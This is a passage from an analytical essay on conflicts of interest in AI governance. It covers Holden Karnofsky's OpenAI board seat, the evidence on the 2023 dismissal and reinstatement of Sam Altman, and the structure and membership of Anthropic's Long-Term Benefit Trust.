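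| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Led alignment research until 2021; joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 |

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI the year after the grant, so he was not funding her employer at the time. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so the grant did not fund it either. Both Amodeis rose to senior posts at OpenAI while Karnofsky was a director, but this timing alone does not show that the grant or his board seat helped either of them.

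Even the people involved have described the grant imprecisely. In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel called it an investment and Karnofsky dated it to 2016.

### Which ties bore on which duties

Karnofsky's duty to Open Philanthropy's donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was to recommend the grants that would do the most good with their money. He lived with two OpenAI researchers and was about to marry the sister of one of them, so he was likely to hear the case for OpenAI often at home and may have found it awkward to turn the laboratory down. As far as the disclosure shows, these interests were not financial. His board seat was also an interest, whether or not it was paid, because it gave him influence and standing in a field he cared about.

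This conflict was fairly easy to manage because Moskovitz and Tuna were only two people. If they knew about the ties and still wanted to go ahead, Karnofsky had not misled them.

As a director, Karnofsky also had a duty to OpenAI's mission, and in that role his job at Open Philanthropy was the outside interest. The two organisations usually had similar goals. But if OpenAI's board had to decide whether to publish risky research, he would have had to set aside his employer's view and decide based on OpenAI's mission.

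Holden Karnofsky's family ties became more relevant to his role on OpenAI's board as time went on. The board oversaw the organisation's senior managers, who by 2019 included his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother, Dario. Under the rules for Form 990, the tax return for charities, Daniela would have counted as his relative but Dario would not.

In 2019 OpenAI also set up a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and only directors without them could vote when the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. OpenAI worded this rule in terms of directors' own stakes. Karnofsky later disclosed that his wife owned equity in OpenAI, which would have given his household a financial interest even if he held none himself. It is not publicly known whether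 he abstained from any votes because of it. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute for federal officials treats a spouse's shares like the official's own.

Open Philanthropy had a duty to the public because it directed money from a tax-exempt foundation and because others in a small field took its grants as a sign of who deserved support. Moskovitz and Tuna could accept a conflict of interest for themselves but not for those people, who needed to know about Karnofsky's household to judge how much weight to give Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant disclosed the personal ties, but a shorter notice from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, mentioned the board seat and not those ties. OpenAI's staff reviewed the longer account before publication, which is a common courtesy to grantees but makes the account less independent.

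Soon after the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that its main harm was to Open Philanthropy's credibility. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. Hoffman replied that if OpenAI did not need the cash, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's backing for OpenAI as a safety project.

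The 3% figure makes his argument look stronger than it is, because it compares the grant with money that OpenAI had not yet received. A young laboratory could well have wanted the $30 million simply as funding. But he was probably right that OpenAI gained credibility. Open Philanthropy hoped that its involvement would make work on AI risk more respectable, and a partnership could hardly do that without also making OpenAI look more responsible.

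### The end of public disclosure

Five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation had come to see some of the disclosures as a needless intrusion into the private lives of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed publicly elsewhere, or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure remained, and either exception could explain why.

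Disclosure continued inside the organisation. Open Philanthropy later published a summary of its procedure, which centred on grant investigators, the staff who assess possible grants:

1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially.
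2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year.
3. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and draws up a second list of "material conflicts" that require action.
4. The investigator may have to tell the other people who approve the grant, hand the assessment to an independent reviewer or withdraw completely. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision could be or look, and whether anyone else could do the job.
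5. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the agreed steps.

As written, this procedure covers more than the laws that apply to companies, charities or officials, none of which requires people to list their close friends and mentors. One of Open Philanthropy's examples of an ongoing conflict was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky was in much the same position once his wife, Daniela Amodei, became a vice president at OpenAI while the grant was still running.

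The procedure looks weakest when the conflict is the executive director's own. The legal team consults the organisation's leaders about how to handle a conflict, and in 2017 the leader was Karnofsky. An ordinary investigator can pass a grant to a colleague, but most of an executive director's colleagues report to the executive director. For a grant like this one, the obvious independent reviewers were the donors or someone outside the organisation.

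Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps most of these steps. Investigators still update their lists every year, and the legal team still recommends measures ranging from telling the other approvers about a conflict to full recusal. However, the public summary no longer mentions a separate list of material conflicts. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

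The main addition is that Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. Exceptions are possible, but the organisation now advises against the kind of arrangement it used to justify the OpenAI grant.

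Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the internal procedure works. If the head of Coefficient Giving recommended a grant to a future brother-in-law's employer, the organisation's current published policies would not require it to tell the public. Some critics also think that anyone with a tie that close should play no part in the decision, whereas Coefficient Giving decides case by case whether to exclude them.

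Open Philanthropy argued against banning every grant that involved a personal connection. Its investigators know their fields well and sometimes know possible grantees personally, so a ban would have ruled out some of its best opportunities. This argument does not apply to recusal, which lets a grant go ahead after someone else has judged it. The privacy argument for keeping ties out of public view is strongest for junior staff and small grantees. A researcher who once dated a grant investigator has done nothing to deserve having the relationship published on a foundation's website.

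Privacy is a much weaker reason for silence when the head of a foundation takes a board seat as part of a $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy could also have protected privacy while removing less, for example by writing that an investigator had a close personal tie to the grantee and that somebody else had reviewed the grant, without naming anyone or describing the tie.

The experiments by Cain, Sah and their colleagues give Open Philanthropy some support, but disclosure worked best when advisers could still avoid the conflict of interest, and a person can't reasonably be expected to end an engagement over a grant. An independent reviewer would probably have protected the donors better than two sentences near the end of a web page. However, the public could read that disclosure, while it cannot tell whether an independent reviewer was involved.

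### Karnofsky's departure and the results of the seat

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, by John Loeber, reconstructs the board's membership from OpenAI's tax returns and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020. He could try to persuade the other directors, but he could not block a decision alone. He stayed on the board after the grant's three years of funding ended.

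The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. According to Loeber, Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start a competitor. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, and the exact date is unknown, but it took his name off its website in October or November.

Karnofsky was right to resign, because almost everything OpenAI's board discussed would have interested a rival laboratory, and a director who must recuse himself from most discussions can contribute little. The timing is harder to defend, because if Loeber's dates are right, he remained a director for most of a year after his wife had left to build a competitor. He may have recused himself from sensitive discussions, but no public record shows whether he did.

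OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, had joined the board. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take over his seat, since she had worked at Open Philanthropy and his name disappeared from the website soon after she arrived. His inference is plausible but unproven. A commenter on Loeber's post objected that the deal for the seat had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended a successor but not imposed one. In the interview with Patel, Karnofsky likewise described the seat as being "for a few years", which counts against Loeber's impression that it was permanent.

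Little public evidence shows what Karnofsky achieved on the board. He told Patel in January 2023 that being part of OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision he had changed. Directors usually have to keep board discussions confidential, so his silence is not a sign of failure. He was also not a neutral judge of his own grant when he spoke to Patel. By then his wife's position at Anthropic gave him a further tie to the industry, and he joined the company himself in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

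Some critics argue that the grant did harm by helping OpenAI speed up AI development. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he thought that OpenAI had set some useful precedents, and that if OpenAI hadn't existed, a similar company that cared less about the risks would probably have taken its place. Defenders of the grant add that OpenAI already existed and had wealthy backers, so without Open Philanthropy's money it would probably have turned to investors sooner.

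If the defenders are right that OpenAI could easily have found the money elsewhere, the grant did little to speed up AI, and Hoffman is more likely to have been right about what OpenAI wanted from the deal. The grant's merit would then depend mostly on whether Karnofsky's influence was worth the credibility Open Philanthropy lent OpenAI, and the public knows almost nothing about that influence.

Christiano, one of the two housemates in the disclosure, has since returned to OpenAI in a role much like Karnofsky's, with a seat on the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the foundation, he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of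 AI to an acceptable level. Karnofsky was only one director and had left five years earlier, so he can hardly be blamed, but the situation Christiano described is some way short of what Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and in more depth after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an answer.

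## The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, about two years after Karnofsky gave up his seat. Altman was reinstated by the following Tuesday. Two of the four directors who voted against him had well-documented ties to effective altruism, and several commentators blamed the movement for his dismissal, but the directors said they had stopped trusting what Altman told them. Much of the evidence on both explanations came out through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused its leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded.

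### Six directors and a charitable mission

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner led strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also worked at the research organisation RAND.

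The board ran a charity that controlled a business in which investors and employees held stakes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purposes. Usually only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI advised investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors could therefore make a decision that cost investors billions if they honestly thought the mission required it, but they could not favour another organisation, such as a competitor or a grantmaker, at the mission's expense.

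David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. His criticisms of OpenAI assumed that their version of the facts was true, but his general account of directors' duties to a charity did not depend on those facts.

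### How strong the ties to effective altruism were

Toner's ties are the easiest to verify, because they consist mostly of jobs. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and, according to Semafor, at several other organisations linked to effective altruism. In 2023 she worked at CSET, which still relied partly on funding from Open Philanthropy.

McCauley's main tie was her seat on the board of Effective Ventures, which made her legally responsible for one of the movement's central charities. Earlier in 2023, MacAskill had named her among a small group of the movement's "senior figures". That is strong evidence of her standing because MacAskill helped found the movement, although the description was his. She and Toner also both sat on GovAI's board.

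D'Angelo had ties to Dustin Moskovitz, effective altruism's largest donor, through Facebook and Asana, but not to the movement itself. Semafor also described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to effective altruism, but that is not evidence of a tie to the movement.

All of this was public, but a director's colleagues may not know it. Sutskever had sat on the board with Toner for two years, yet he testified in 2025 that he had only "vague knowledge" that she had been associated with Open Philanthropy.

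### The dismissal and its reversal

Most of the following sequence comes from trial evidence reported by Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and by Local News Matters (2026).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn | Sutskever tells D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about his concerns. They ask for evidence, and he sends them a 52-page memo. |
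| 16 November | The four of them sign a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. |
| 17 November | They tell Altman by video call and announce that he "was not consistently candid" with the board. They also remove Brockman from the board, and he resigns as president. |
| 18–19 November | The directors talk to Anthropic about a merger, publicly stand by their decision, and replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. |
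| 20 November | Employees threaten to leave for Microsoft in a letter that more than 750 eventually sign. Murati signs first, and Sutskever signs too. |
| 21 November | The board agrees to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board, and D'Angelo stays. |

Much of the memo came from Murati's complaints, but within days of Altman's dismissal she was campaigning for his return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her own choice would decide it.

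### The case that effective altruism drove the vote

Commentators blamed effective altruism before any director had explained the decision in detail. Khosla, who was OpenAI's first venture investor and stood to lose money, wrote that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. More awkwardly for the movement, Jaan Tallinn, one of its major donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He was talking about whether such boards can withstand pressure, which has little to do with why the directors voted to dismiss Altman.

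Semafor's argument was partly about competence. It described effective altruists as detached from practical expertise, and cited an early report that the board had taken no advice from lawyers or communications staff. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Such inexperience is not specific to effective altruists, so his account supports Semafor's criticism of the board's competence more than its criticism of the movement.

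Some of the court evidence better supports the view that the directors' beliefs mattered. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from Toner's deposition about a long dispute over new directors. The board had considered adding an AI safety expert, and its candidates included Paul Christiano, who was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. Toner said Altman had contributed significantly to the resulting deadlock, and McCauley testified that the deadlock had "exacerbated" the directors' concerns about him. The directors' views on AI risk affected whom they wanted on the board, and therefore what they disagreed with Altman about.

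After the dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. Although this sounded like fanaticism to critics, a strict lawyer with no interest in effective altruism could have given the same answer, because a charity's directors have no duty to keep its subsidiary alive at any cost. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting OpenAI be destroyed would be right, though he was sure that these were not among them.

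### The case that the directors had lost trust

Three weeks after the dismissal, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that it had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. She and McCauley kept to this account in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), writing that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

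McCauley was more specific in her deposition. Besides the dispute over new directors, she agreed with a lawyer that five incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman said that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. The safety board was a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed risky models before release.
- He did not tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without that review.
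- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, did not need the safety board's review.

These were answers to leading questions, so the lawyer probably chose the wording and emphasis. Most of the incidents concern safety procedures, but Toner's statement that the dismissal was not about AI safety can still be true if the directors were more concerned about being misled about the reviews than about the models themselves. Even so, a director who worries about AI will probably take a false statement about a safety review more seriously than one who doesn't.

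The evidence for the incidents varies in quality. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors had seen screenshots about this, but the screenshots in that part of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked with the company lawyer involved, and he conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. The accounts from Sutskever and the directors therefore do not independently corroborate Murati's on this point.

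The directors also had first-hand reasons to distrust Altman that did not depend on Murati. McCauley knew what she herself had and had not said about Toner. During Toner's testimony, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The directors also found out for themselves that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

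Altman denied the charge. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026).

Several of Altman's accusers had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that could compete with OpenAI. But Murati had put her complaints about Altman's management in writing in September 2022, when she still worked for him. Sutskever also had financial reasons to favour OpenAI, because he still owned shares in it, which had risen in value, and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

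### What the review and the jury decided

After Altman's return, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described the decision and its reasons. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting him respond.

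The new board had reasons to welcome some of these conclusions, such as the finding that nobody had worried about product safety, which helped it keep its chief executive and reassure customers. McCauley also doubted that Bret Taylor, who served on the committee and chaired the new board, could be impartial. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and McCauley recalled that Taylor himself had said his many connections to Altman might be a problem. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

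The findings that favoured the old directors are more persuasive because the new board gained nothing from them. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to O'Brien and Hadero.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that verdict in May 2026 in less than two hours (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

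Loss of trust in Altman explains the vote better than effective altruism does. Sutskever, who has no documented tie to the movement, started the process and argued for dismissal. D'Angelo, whose only ties were to Moskovitz, also voted for it. Toner and McCauley held two of the six board seats, so they could not have removed Altman by themselves.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If the two seats held by directors with ties to effective altruism had gone to people from the commercial start-up world, whom Altman preferred, they might well have warned him instead of dismissing him. Effective altruism may therefore have influenced who held the seats more than what those directors decided that week.

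### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. It mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Toner testified that Altman asked to speak to her about the paper and was worried about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

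Toner published the paper under her own name, but it is less clear whether she warned the other directors first. Altman asked to speak to her after it came out, which suggests that he had not known what was in it.

Helen Toner's two roles conflicted. As a researcher, she owed readers a frank comparison of AI companies, and as a director, she owed loyalty to OpenAI's mission. Readers had more reason to fear that her board seat would make her too kind to OpenAI, but she criticised it publicly. OpenAI's other directors could reasonably complain that she had embarrassed the organisation during a federal investigation. But her duty was to the mission, not OpenAI's reputation, and she may have thought public criticism served the mission.

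The paper is weak evidence that she had a conflict of interest in favour of Anthropic. Nobody appears to have reported that she owned Anthropic shares or had been offered a job there, and the paper shows only that she had a good opinion of a competitor. Under the NICE code's test for published opinions, the paper would have become an interest to declare a month later, when the board discussed merging with Anthropic, although it was already public by then.

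The dispute over Toner's paper created a more ordinary conflict of interest. Once Altman was discussing her removal, she had a personal reason to want him gone. So did D'Angelo, whom Altman had tried to remove that April. Directors often have to judge an executive who wants them off the board, and if they all stepped aside, an executive could disqualify any critic by threatening to remove them. But the conflict was still a reason to give Altman a hearing, which WilmerHale found the board had not done.

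### The talks about merging with Anthropic

On the weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI's directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic and putting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. The participants agree that these talks took place but disagree about who started them and who supported the idea.

| Question | Sutskever's deposition (2025) | Toner's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Who made contact? | Either Toner or Anthropic, he did not know which | She did not make the call happen |
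| Who supported a merger? | The other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and Toner the most | No director supported it, as far as she recalls |
| Why did it fail? | Anthropic raised practical obstacles | – |

Toner called Sutskever's account "false" in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quoted. At the trial she said that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. The two statements are compatible, since a director can consider an option without supporting it, but what she said at the trial is closer to Sutskever's account than the word "false" suggests.

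Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. If she and Toner are both right, another director or someone acting for the board made the approach.

The board had few alternatives by then. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an automated summary of a news story, OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive. One would expect almost any board in that position to make an offer to a well-qualified outsider.

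OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy suggested a different motive when she questioned Sutskever. She asked him about connections between Toner and Anthropic. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, as had Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, ran Anthropic with her brother Dario. Both Amodeis were on the call with OpenAI's directors. Eddy also asked whether Karnofsky was associated with Anthropic, which he did not join until 2025.

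The chain of connections is accurate, but it does not show that Toner would gain from a merger, and few conflict-of-interest rules would cover a former boss's wife. The financial link is stronger. Moskovitz, the main donor to Open Philanthropy, still held his early stake in Anthropic, the company whose merger with OpenAI Toner was discussing, and Open Philanthropy funded her employer, CSET. That interest is real but indirect, and Toner shared it only if she thought CSET's funding might depend on her choice.

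D'Angelo had a more direct interest. His company, Quora, sold access to chatbots, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, through Poe, so a merger would have combined two of its suppliers, and he could have gained or lost from that. Sutskever was not neutral either. He held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, and his memo described old quarrels at OpenAI that involved both Amodeis, including Dario's wish to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.

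By Thompson's definition, D'Angelo and Sutskever had clear conflicts of interest over a merger, and Toner had a weaker one. It is not publicly known whether any of them raised these interests on the calls. The talks ended almost at once, before Delaware's rules on interested directors would have mattered. If the talks had continued, the board would have struggled to find two directors with no interest at all to review the terms. McCauley was the best candidate, though her seat at Effective Ventures would have drawn objections.

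### What the directors stood to gain or lose

| Director | Known financial interest in November 2023 | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Said he had no OpenAI equity; owned its start-up fund; invested in Helion, a possible supplier | No |
| Greg Brockman | Stake in OpenAI; interest in Helion | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | About $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Ran Quora, a customer of OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
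| Helen Toner | None reported | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | None reported | Yes |

The two directors with the best-documented ties to effective altruism had the least money at stake. Of the four directors who signed the dismissal, Sutskever had the most. Changing sides three days after the vote protected his money, but he testified that he had not been worried about his shares and had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His first vote makes this easier to believe, because it put that money at risk.

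The start-up fund caused the most trouble. D'Angelo heard about its odd structure from other guests at a dinner and emailed the board, and the directors then learned that Altman owned it. Toner testified that Altman had a financial stake in the fund and had not disclosed it, although the board counted him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman's ownership does not by itself show how much of the fund's profit he kept. But if his stake was a financial interest in OpenAI, only three of the six directors were independent, and OpenAI's rules required a majority to be.

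At the trial, Musk's lawyer also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest.

Altman and Brockman handled their interests in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, more conventionally. When OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, both disclosed those interests to the board and did not vote. Shivon Zilis, then a director, was still uneasy about the proposal, which she thought came "out of left field" because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. The other directors could not tell from the recusals whether the deal would have reached them if Altman had not been an investor.

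The largest financial interests were outside the boardroom. Microsoft had invested $13 billion. When Microsoft was discussing whether to hire OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such groups "superstakeholders" and argues that OpenAI protected its mission from shareholders but not from partners and employees with a share in its future profits. Many of the employees who signed the letter had a lot to lose, but they also had other reasons to sign. The directors had given them only a vague explanation and had gone through two interim chief executives in three days. Nobody can tell from the signatures which motives mattered most, but the employees deserve the same scrutiny as Toner.

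### How earlier directors with competing interests left

OpenAI's board had not been very consistent in handling directors' ties to competitors, including some much closer than Toner's. Musk left the board in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on how to raise money. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that he had been planning a rival laboratory at Tesla. Karnofsky left in 2021 over his wife's role at Anthropic.

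Zilis joined the board in 2020. She had worked at three of Musk's companies, and in 2018 she had asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he said yes. In 2021 she had twins with him, and they agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board decided that she could stay, and she remained until 2023. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director. Even if that is true, the other directors had spent months unable to judge the risk. Her silence was a more serious failure of disclosure than anything in the public record about Toner or McCauley.

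Reid Hoffman, an early investor, co-founded a competitor called Inflection while on the board. In October 2022 Sutskever told colleagues he felt "betrayed". Altman replied that Hoffman had made a careless decision but was "generally a good board member". Hoffman had left the board before Altman was dismissed.

In the months that followed, the directors agreed on a rule. According to Toner, it barred directors from close involvement with a company that was training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. The rule would not allow Hoffman's position at Inflection. It would allow Toner's past job at Open Philanthropy and D'Angelo's job at Quora, because Quora's Poe used other companies' models. Toner was therefore surprised when Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and he should probably step down. Brockman gave a different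 reason, saying that staff were confused by D'Angelo being both a customer and a director. Toner concluded that they were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. Her account is one-sided, and a director who buys from the company he oversees does have a conflict of interest, but the rule the board had agreed on permitted this one.

Altman's dealings with Will Hurd, another former director, also worried Toner. Hurd was campaigning for political office, and Altman expected him to return to the board afterwards. Toner testified that Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign, and dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. The donation would have made it hard for Hurd to supervise Altman if he had returned to the board.

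In March 2024 OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and three new directors, and Altman rejoined the board. In his 2025 deposition, a lawyer asked him which of the companies he had backed while at the start-up incubator Y Combinator did business with OpenAI. He named Reddit and said a conflicts committee kept the full list.

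## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of up to five outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic but elect a majority of its board. Anthropic announced it in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Both companies had designed their governance for the possibility that their leaders might have to choose between the mission and a lot of money. OpenAI had put a charity in control of its business, while Anthropic kept its shareholders and added the trust.

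All five of the first trustees had documented ties to effective altruism. Of the four current trustees, only the chair has a known personal tie to the movement. Whether this change made the trust more independent depends partly on which matters more, independence from the movement's donors or independence from Anthropic.

### How the trust works

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic began with externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who took no part in it, such as the factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including "fundamental threats to humanity", and thought that directors who answer only to shareholders would tend to neglect them.

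Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors could neglect that purpose with little risk. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder with a duty to the purpose and no stake in the profits.

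Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes the current rules, using the final prospectus for the company's stock market listing in November 2026:

1. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect four of the seven directors. They can also remove them.
2. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote.
3. The full board oversees the company and supervises its chief executive.
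4. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.
5. When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees choose a successor by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board.

One of the four seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. If that approval has to come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trustees fully control only three of the seven seats.

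Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid executives from releasing a model that the trustees consider dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise against the release and, if the directors ignore them, replace the directors they appointed with people who would stop it. Because replacing directors is slow and drastic, the trust has to work mainly by making directors consider in advance whom they answer to.

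Trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further, describing the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only notice, and with notice alone the trustees could block an action only through their directors.

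Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. The public, whose interests the trust exists to protect, has no part in choosing any of the trustees.

### The trustees since 2023

| Trustee | Served | Main post while a trustee | Documented EA tie | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | 2023 to now | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | – |
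| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND | Founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy | Took a government post |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | GiveWell has funded Evidence Action | End of term |
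| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Ran two of the movement's central organisations | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to now | Head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | No personal tie known; Open Philanthropy has funded CNAS | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment until July | No personal tie known | Joined Anthropic as an executive |
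| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to now | Fellow at the Brookings Institution | No personal tie known | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to now | Physicist at Harvard | No personal tie known | – |

The first five trustees' ties to effective altruism varied widely in strength. Robinson's whole job was to run organisations within the movement, while Bahl ran a charity that the movement's evaluators rated highly.

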